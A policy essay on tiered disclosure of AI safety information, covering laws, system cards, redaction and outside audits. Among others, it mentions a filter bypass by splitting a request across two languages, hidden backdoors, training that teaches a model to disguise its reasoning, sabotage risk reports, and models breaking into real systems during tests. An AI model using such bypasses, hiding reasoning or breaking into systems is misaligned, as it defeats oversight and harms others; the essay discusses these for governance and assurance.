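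A platform that knows about this gap can add other checks, and OpenAI is now under pressure to explain and reduce it. The figures show how often the classifier fails, but not how to make it fail. Rodriguez and colleagues say fear of criticism or liability is a major obstacle to publishing such results, but they respond that hiding a risk does not remove it. Weak competition may be another obstacle, since an earlier article in Tech Policy Press argued that model cards spread elsewhere partly because developers were competing for users.

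Organisations have to apply for access to OpenAI's classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from ROOST, a non-profit that makes safety software. They must be able to review flagged material and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the same centre. Nobody could publish those images, which are illegal to possess in most countries.

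This division is sensible, but it prevents readers from repeating the tests, so they have to trust OpenAI's figures. The unflattering result for Black children makes the card somewhat more believable, because a company inventing its results would be unlikely to include that one.

### X's recommendation engine

The social network X has disclosed far more about how its "For You" feed ranks posts, and anyone who posts there has an incentive to adapt. X released code for the feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and has updated it several times since. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that one early release seemed to lack the weightings, so it was unclear why certain posts were so prominent.

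On 13 August, X published its working ranking coefficients and the filters that can remove a post from recommendations. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) led with the finding that copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as a like. The coefficients apply to the model's predictions of what a viewer will do. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the two contribute equally to the post's score. Getting a few friends to copy the link may therefore raise a post's score less than the headline suggests.

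Within about two weeks, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) was explaining to musicians how video uploads, replies and penalties for links affected their promotion. Whether following this advice counts as gaming depends on X's goal. If the goal is to keep people on the site, a musician who uploads a video instead of linking to one is doing what the rule is meant to encourage, but if it is to show people the best music, she has gained an advantage without making better music.

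The disclosure also helps users who suspect that X has hidden their posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reports that the August update lets users check their posts for restrictions. This check is probably more useful than the code to someone with a complaint.

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, helped with the release at the invitation of SpaceXAI, X's owner. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) warns against simply publishing the "running weights", meaning the weights of the model in use, not the ranking coefficients. Tang says this could lead to fraud-related risks but does not explain how. One plausible danger is that scammers could run the model on their own computers and test thousands of posts without X noticing. On the live site, each attempt takes time and may get the account banned.

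Tang adds that publishing the weights alone would not show which system X was running. X could publish one model and run another, or change the model the next day. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Elon Musk promised to release all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the running system.

Tang's alternative is a general proposal for AI models, with three steps:

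1. The developer publishes a hash of each version it runs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one parameter would produce a different code.
2. The developer runs the tests for its system card in a protected computing environment that keeps a complete, unalterable record.
3. The developer deposits an exact copy of the model, to be made public on a schedule fixed in advance, so that anyone can later check the hash and the test record.

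Before the release date, cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing a model's weights, that it produced a particular output. Scammers would learn almost nothing from a hash, but if X secretly swapped the model, someone could discover it later.

A hash only identifies a model, so posters would still not know whether the model treated them fairly until X released the weights. Choosing when to release them is also harder for a recommendation engine than for the models Tang mainly discusses. Tang suggests releasing a model once public models are more capable in every risky area. For X, the natural time to release a version would be after replacing it, but scammers could still learn a lot from the old version if the new one worked in much the same way.

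## Rules on who is told what

Under tiered disclosure, a developer tells some audiences more than others about the same system. A regulator might read a filter's exact settings, for example, while the public learns only how often the filter fails. This is more restrictive than writing a leaflet for patients and a long report for engineers, because a patient who asks for the long report may not get it. It is less restrictive than Tang's plan for X, which would keep a model secret from everyone until a set date.

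Some rules limit who sees the most dangerous details because few people need them. An evaluator may need the text of an attack to repeat it, but most customers only need to know that the attack exists and whether there is a fix. If the developer gives the text to five evaluators instead of publishing it, the public loses little, and a criminal has to find the attack some other way.

The more people a tier includes, the less it protects a secret. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200. An adversary can also join a large tier, much as the copiers of Claude did with their fraudulent accounts, so a tier open to every paying customer provides hardly any secrecy.

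Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose sharing exact attack methods only through trusted channels, which is a simple form of tiered disclosure. They would also make parts of the card optional, such as the hosting platform and the software that runs the model, so that companies don't have to reveal valuable intellectual property. In their health chatbot example, the new card links to an internal report on the incident.

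They want software to fill in the card automatically from the developer's records, including its filter thresholds, but they also want those thresholds kept from the public. A developer that followed both recommendations could accidentally publish confidential information. To prevent this, it would need to label each field with the audience allowed to read it and generate a separate version of the card for each audience.

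### Three tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides information about general-purpose models in Article 53 and its annexes:

| Recipient | What the developer provides | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Design, size, training methods, data sources, computing power, energy use and test results | On request |
| Downstream developers, who build products on the model | Capabilities and limits, instructions for integrating the model, design, size, and the type and origin of the data | The developer keeps it available to them |
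| The public | A summary of the content used for training | The developer publishes it |

Downstream developers should learn enough to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, although the model's developer may protect its trade secrets. Downstream developers have no right to the figures on computing power or energy. Journalists and patients have no right to either file. The public summary follows a European Commission template and includes the web domains that supplied the most content.

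Developers of some open models do not have to prepare the two non-public files, because anyone can already inspect the weights and design. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of those models also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office and give it more detail about their tests.

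A regulator that collects many companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. Article 78 partly addresses this risk. Authorities may request only strictly necessary information, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They must also keep confidential any trade secrets, source code, and information whose release would harm public security or an investigation.

The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or help the police, to register them in an EU database, most of which is public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

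Unlike public entries, entries in the secure section omit the short description of the data a system uses and how it works, which is close to what the Dutch court found missing in the SyRI case. Supervisors can still demand the technical documentation. The public also can't see the name and purpose of a system in the secure section, even when publishing them would not help an offender. A better rule would set secrecy separately for each field, since a police force could often disclose that it uses face-matching software without revealing how to avoid a match.

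The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summarised versions only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The published report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to mark what they removed.

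The duties for general-purpose models began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk rules, including those for policing, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the policing rules to as late as December 2027. The police database is therefore a poorer guide to current practice than the rules on general-purpose models.

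### Trade secrets and a phone contract

The AI Act's tiers mostly concern companies and authorities. A person who wants to know why a program rejected her can sometimes rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The EU Court of Justice explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrets.

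The court held that a company in this position must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Telling the person how far the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot replace that decision with a rule like Austria's, which normally put trade secrets first.

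The judgment reduces the conflict between explanation and secrecy. The formula is the part that would be most useful to a competitor, and most customers could not use it. A customer who is told "you would have passed if you had no unpaid bills" knows what to dispute but learns little about the formula, although many such explanations together could reveal more. The ruling also takes the final say over what to disclose away from the company that claims the secret. However, it helps only people whose own data a company has used in this kind of decision. A researcher studying whether the program treats poor districts unfairly would need some other right.

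### Redaction in California

California's SB 53 relies much more on publication. The law covers "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, describes two kinds of document that these large developers must publish.

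One is a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, which has to describe how the developer:

- decides whether a model is dangerous
- chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to incidents
- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

If the developer changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

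The other is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, due by the time of release. It covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

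The developer can redact information when this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A useful notice might read, "We removed two sentences about a weakness in our biology filter because an attacker could use them before we finish the repair." Readers would learn what kind of information is missing and when to ask for it again. They would learn neither from "Redacted for security reasons." The law does not set how specific a notice must be, and it does not require the developer to restore the removed text once the danger has passed.

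California also requires developers to report some information confidentially. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know can read them. Developers generally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the same office. Neither kind of report is available under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year.

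But the unredacted framework and transparency report do not automatically go to the office and can stay in the developer's own files. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to give the state's Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracker. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

In California, the public learns that a passage is missing, but the state may never read it. The regulator reads the full report under the EU's code, but the public may not know that anything is missing. The two rules are compatible, and a company that follows both would tell the public that passages are missing and let at least one regulator read them.

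### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the same five-year period (New York State Senate, 2026).

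New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but New York's law requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", and California's law lacks that phrase. A regulator could use it against a vague framework.

The reporting rules differ more:

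| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who sets the schedule for reports on internal use, if not quarterly | The developer | The developer, with the state's agreement |
| First annual report by the state | 2027 | 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

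The figure for California's fines comes from the state code as published by Counsel Stack (2026), and the one for New York's comes from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department might use it to specify what a redaction notice must contain, which would be an easy improvement.

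Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third state law in July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it takes effect in 2027. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up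 evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, but any of them would make the government less dependent on what companies choose to publish. They would not override stronger state laws, so the states' rules on redaction would probably survive.

### NIST's draft standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a voluntary standard for AI documentation. The latest version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), dates from July 2026 and covers datasets and models. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be final. It will then propose the text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards, where other countries can change it.

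In their draft, Amironesei and Dunietz accept tiered disclosure, expecting public documents to be less comprehensive than those for customers, partners or regulators, especially about trade secrets and personal information. They also ask developers to distribute documents with as few steps and approvals as their objectives allow. A developer could follow this advice by letting anyone download a model card but requiring an application for the full test records.

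The draft defines "judiciousness" as including only what is useful to the public and appropriate to disclose. Under the draft, public documents should leave out "private, proprietary, or legally impermissible information". An earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), used "legally compromising" instead of "legally impermissible". A test showing that a company ignored a known defect could be legally compromising without being illegal to publish, so under the old wording the company could have cited the standard as a reason to hide it.

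Even the new wording is less demanding than California's law. Information can be proprietary without being a trade secret, and under the advice on judiciousness, developers need not mark or justify what they leave out. A developer that uses the standard to write its California transparency report would still have to follow the state's rules on redaction.

The draft also does not cover whole AI systems. Amironesei and Dunietz say that practices for documenting them are less mature, and they treat a separate filter on a model's outputs as outside the model. Much of the information that developers most want to keep from attackers is about such filters, so the draft offers little help with the hardest decisions.

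### Five passages from one system card

Suppose a large Californian developer is about to release a model called Heron in California and the EU. Its full system card contains these five passages:

- **Medicines.** "Heron gave the wrong dose for 9% of questions about children's medicines, compared with 3% for adults' medicines."
- **Data mix.** "Scientific papers made up 12% of the training text, and we used each paper four times."
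- **Weapons tests.** "Without safeguards, Heron gave useful help in 14 of 50 tests on biological weapons. With safeguards, it did so in one."
- **Filter.** "The biology filter misses a forbidden request if the user splits it between two languages."
- **Evaluators.** "We released Heron two weeks before the outside evaluators finished their work."

A sensible division might look like this:

| Passage | Public | Downstream developers | Regulators |
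|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | In full | In full | In full |
| Data mix | Main sources only | Main sources and how the developer selected them | In full |
| Weapons tests | In full | In full | In full |
| Filter | A notice that something is missing | A warning not to rely on the filter alone | In full |
| Evaluators | In full | In full | In full |

The medicines passage may be the most useful of the five to ordinary readers. It should be public because parents and hospitals could use it to avoid harm, and it gives an attacker nothing of value. But California's law does not require the developer to publish it. That law covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and wrong doses usually harm one patient at a time. Under the EU's rules, authorities can request the test results, and a company building a medical chatbot should learn of such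 a serious limitation. None of these AI rules guarantees that the public will see the passage, though another law might, such as one on medical devices.

The data mix is a plausible trade secret. Knowing the proportions could save a rival months of experiments, but a patient or a bank could do almost nothing with them. EU authorities can ask for details of the data, and the public summary can name the main sources without giving the proportions. If the developer included the passage in a document that California required, it could redact the passage, but it should give trade secrecy as the reason, not public safety.

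The weapons results are harder to classify because they are both alarming and useful. California requires a summary of such results. The developer should publish the numbers, because a hospital or government deciding whether to use Heron needs to know that the safeguards sometimes fail. It should withhold what Heron wrote in the tests where they failed. Even most regulators don't need those answers, and the EU's principle of requesting only what is strictly necessary would support limiting them to a few specialists.

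The filter passage is the best candidate for redaction. It describes a method that anyone could use immediately, and the public would lose little by waiting until the filter is fixed. Downstream developers need a warning in the meantime, but there may be thousands of them, so the warning should not mention languages. The developer should publish the passage once the filter works.

The passage about the evaluators meets none of the grounds for redaction. It reveals no method of attack, and a missed deadline is not a trade secret. California requires developers to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved, and leaving out that the evaluators had not finished could make that summary misleading. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

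### Embarrassment presented as danger

The developer may disagree with this division. It could replace the sentence about the evaluators with "Details of testing arrangements removed to protect cybersecurity", and readers could not tell whether the missing text described a password or a broken promise. If the grounds for redaction are broad, the developer makes the first decision about what is dangerous, even though it has the most to hide.

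California's safeguards against this are fairly weak. A redaction has to be necessary, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is. The developer must explain the redaction only as far as the danger permits, so a company that claims a serious enough danger can also explain less. If the state finds a violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

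A company may not need to redact information to withhold it. California asks for summaries of risk assessments, and every summary leaves things out. If a developer never mentions an embarrassing test, it hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to notify readers. The rule against misleading statements would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the omission. This may be a bigger loophole than the grounds for redaction, because a redaction at least shows outsiders where something was removed.

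It is hard to tell how often companies abuse these rules, because the best evidence would be the text they removed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work for a software company, offer the informed opinion that the industry "collectively and continuously" overclassifies its data. The Dutch government's secrecy about SyRI is a more concrete warning, because people already knew or expected many of the indicators it was protecting.

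The law could narrow the grounds for redaction, perhaps to public safety and national security. This would stop companies from citing trade secrets, but it would also force Heron's developer to publish its data mix, and a company could still withhold an embarrassing passage by labeling it a danger to the public. Wrongful disclosure is also harder to correct than wrongful withholding, because a court can order a company to publish the evaluators passage a year later, but attackers who have read the filter passage will still know what it says.

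That difference favours letting companies redact first, if someone else can review the decision soon afterwards. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already takes this approach to trade secrets by requiring the company to hand the disputed information to an authority or a court. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California's legislators cited in SB 53, similarly called their approach "trust but verify". SB 53's five-year rule preserves the evidence for such a review but does not require one. Without independent checks on redactions, a company that hides an embarrassing passage mainly risks being reported by an employee.

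## Outside auditors who see what is not published

Readers of Heron's system card could not tell whether the model gives the wrong dose for 9% of questions about children's medicines. The developer could have made up the number, and it could also make up a description of how it ran the test. Readers need evidence from a source the developer doesn't control, or records that would be hard to fake.

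A developer can also mislead people without writing anything false. Suppose Heron's developer ran the weapons tests with safeguards five times, and the model gave useful help in 1, 4, 6, 3 and 5 of the 50 tests. The card's figure of one in 50 is accurate for the first run, but the average is nearly four. Even an expert could not discover this from the card alone, but an auditor with the test log could in minutes. The log might contain dangerous answers, but nobody would have to publish it, because the public would only need to hear that the card had reported the best of five runs.

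### What each kind of access can check

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the best-known argument for giving auditors more than a chat window. With black-box access, an auditor learns only about the inputs she tries. If she tries 1,000 typical conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, since a model that failed that often would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures. She is even less likely to find a failure that depends on an unusual phrase. When she does find a failure, she can't see its cause, so she may not know whether a later fix removed the cause or only blocked her example.

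With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and try the most promising ones. She can also train the model a little further to check whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. But in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could hide a backdoor in one simple type of model so well that an inspector with all its parameters would not find it.

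Some facts, such as how many times a company ran a test, can't be found in a model's outputs or parameters. To learn them, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to the company's records, and ideally interviews with its staff.

| Claim about Heron | Black-box access | White-box access | Records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for 9% of children's medicine questions | Can check with new questions | Can check with new questions | Can check how the company got the figure |
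| Scientific papers were 12% of the training text | Can't check | Can barely check | Can check |
| Useful help in 14 of 50 weapons tests without safeguards | Can check only if the company turns the safeguards off | Can check | Can check if the company kept the answers |
| Release came before the evaluators finished | Can't check | Can't check | Can check |

Questions about records can expose mistakes that the company didn't know about. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes such a case. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that testing alone could not establish. One was that training had put no pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked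 for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

Something similar happened in August 2026. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed while gathering material to share with METR that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

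White-box access also exposes the company to theft, so Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal protections. An auditor could run her tools through an interface that doesn't reveal the parameters, or work on the company's premises. She could also sign a confidentiality agreement like those financial auditors sign.

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a developer grants more access, it usually negotiates a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what gets published. Access has been growing, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

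### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, gives two reasons why public transparency alone can't justify trust in the leading developers. Many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Outsiders are also right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. A developer could address the first problem by showing its records to its own expert, but outsiders would still have reason to doubt the findings.

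Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. A model that is harmless with its filters on could be dangerous if employees use it without them, and even a careful test of the public product would not reveal this. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

Audits can differ greatly in how much an auditor takes on trust, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

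| Level | What the auditor does | Judgement in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses mainly a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
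| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is hard to achieve because an auditor may read every record the company shows her and still not know whether it keeps a second set, or runs a second model in another building. To rule that out, she would need to account for all of the company's computers, not only those it shows her. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the top two levels was technically or organisationally feasible, and recommended research and trials to make them feasible.

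The levels should make it harder to present a quick check as a full audit. An AAL-1 auditor of Heron might report, "The filter blocked 96% of our requests, and the company told us that customers use the same version." An AAL-2 auditor would try to confirm that customers use the same version.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. They would combine occasional deep assessments, automatic monitoring, and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

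Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and may gain money or influence if audits become routine. They are also among the few people who have done this work. Companies accept a milder form of the idea. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, says outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add independence, but it repeatedly qualifies this with "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when an assessment is appropriate.

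### What auditors do with the flaws they find

An auditor who finds a flaw has to decide, as a developer does, whom to tell and when. AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard for outside evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover, so that developers and everyone else know in advance what an evaluator intends to do.

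Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, wrote its policy to meet this requirement. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, divides flaws into two kinds:

- **Security vulnerabilities** are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, and could give malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon. A specific, feasible fix must also exist. Ordinary software holes belong here, and so do a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work for almost any request.
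- **Behavioural flaws** cover most of what Transluce studies, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health.

Transluce generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first and to the public within 60 days. The two sides can agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other companies whose systems could be affected.

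Developers are not assured the same advance notice of behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case, asking whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions and nobody knows how to stop it, an attacker would gain almost nothing from the news, and withholding it for 60 days would mostly keep families from choosing a safer product.

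A security vulnerability must by definition have a feasible fix, which seems to exclude some dangerous flaws. For example, a jailbreak for a model that people have already downloaded may help someone make a weapon, but no developer can repair every copy. That jailbreak is more dangerous than many flaws that meet the definition. Transluce has an exception for such cases, which lets it withhold details likely to do more harm than good.

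Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts it used in an attack. This is sensible, because a developer that had seen every prompt could block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce can then use the withheld prompts to test whether the fix works.

Another exception allows a confidentiality agreement to override the policy. Developers are most likely to demand such agreements when they grant the deepest access, so the policy may be weakest for the evaluations that could reveal the most.

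### Reading both versions of Anthropic's reports

Someone who reads both the full and published versions of a document can judge whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full text and the planned public version of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference.

METR assessed four things:

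1. **Scope.** What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification.** Were the reasons it gave the public correct?
3. **Balance.** Did the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
4. **Materiality.** Did the missing text matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed from one another, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic said it had removed these passages to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that those reasons applied and found the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut, which readers could not have checked themselves.

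METR asked for one change. Some of the hidden text covered how much more capable the newer models were than earlier ones, and METR recommended summarizing it because it thought this was important to the argument. Anthropic then described in the public version what kind of information it had shared. Readers still can't see the figures, but they know that an outsider saw them and found them relevant.

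Besides the two versions of the report, METR had internal documents, answers to its questions and permission to interview employees. It asked to interview people who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found more problems with the redactions. Anthropic had removed five passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR thought the label for the safety passage should also have mentioned operational security. One of the other four contained no intellectual property, though METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of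 one passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that disclosing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

These complaints are small, but they come from a kind of check that California's law on redaction lacks. METR's reviews are also some of the only direct evidence on whether developers use claims of danger to justify withholding embarrassing material. METR found no sign of this in these two reports. That is only mildly reassuring about Anthropic, because it knew when it made the cuts that METR would read both versions, and it is very little evidence about companies that have never invited an outside review.

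The method also misses information that was never in the report. METR said that Anthropic had privately told it various things that were in neither version, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving them out was appropriate. The same gap appeared in a review of a different report. That report drew on evidence that Anthropic had not published, but METR (2026) had no specific redactions to assess.

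Sometimes the public version differs from the private one only in its wording. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 and wouldn't have learned how unsure the company was.

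METR had much deeper access for its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The study's access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though its breadth may not be.

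The public saw much less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

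The reason Anthropic gave is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from what has sped up another laboratory's research. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. They would lose little from the redactions if any competent auditor would report the same thing after seeing the evidence.

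### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Cryptography may eventually let a company prove some claims without showing the evidence to anyone, even an auditor. The basic tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a method from the 1980s for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a company has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. It wants to convince a colour-blind auditor that they are different colours. The auditor hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. A company employee then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which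 ball is red.

A similar proof could support a claim about Heron. The developer would first publish a hash of the model, as in Tang's proposal, so that it could not switch models later. The auditor would then send 1,000 questions about children's medicines, and the developer would return Heron's answers with a proof that the model with that hash had produced them. The auditor could work out the error rate from the answers without seeing the model's parameters.

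The main practical limit is that producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The proof shows that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that customers use the same model or that the questions were any good. A proof can also show that a company calculated correctly from its training log even if the log is false, so someone still has to check that the log describes what happened.

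Secure hardware is usually much cheaper. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or change, then sign a statement identifying the program. The developer could load Heron's parameters into the sealed area and the auditor could load her questions, and both would see only the score. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train its next model to answer them.

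However, everyone has to trust the chip's maker and design. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the secret keys that Intel's SGX technology used to sign such statements. Someone with those keys could forge a statement that a test had taken place. Intel issued fixes, but an auditor can't rule out that someone has found another way to extract the keys.

### Who pays, who publishes and who leaks

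An auditor whose income comes from the company she audits has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. AI companies differ from these factories, but auditors they choose and pay have much the same incentive.

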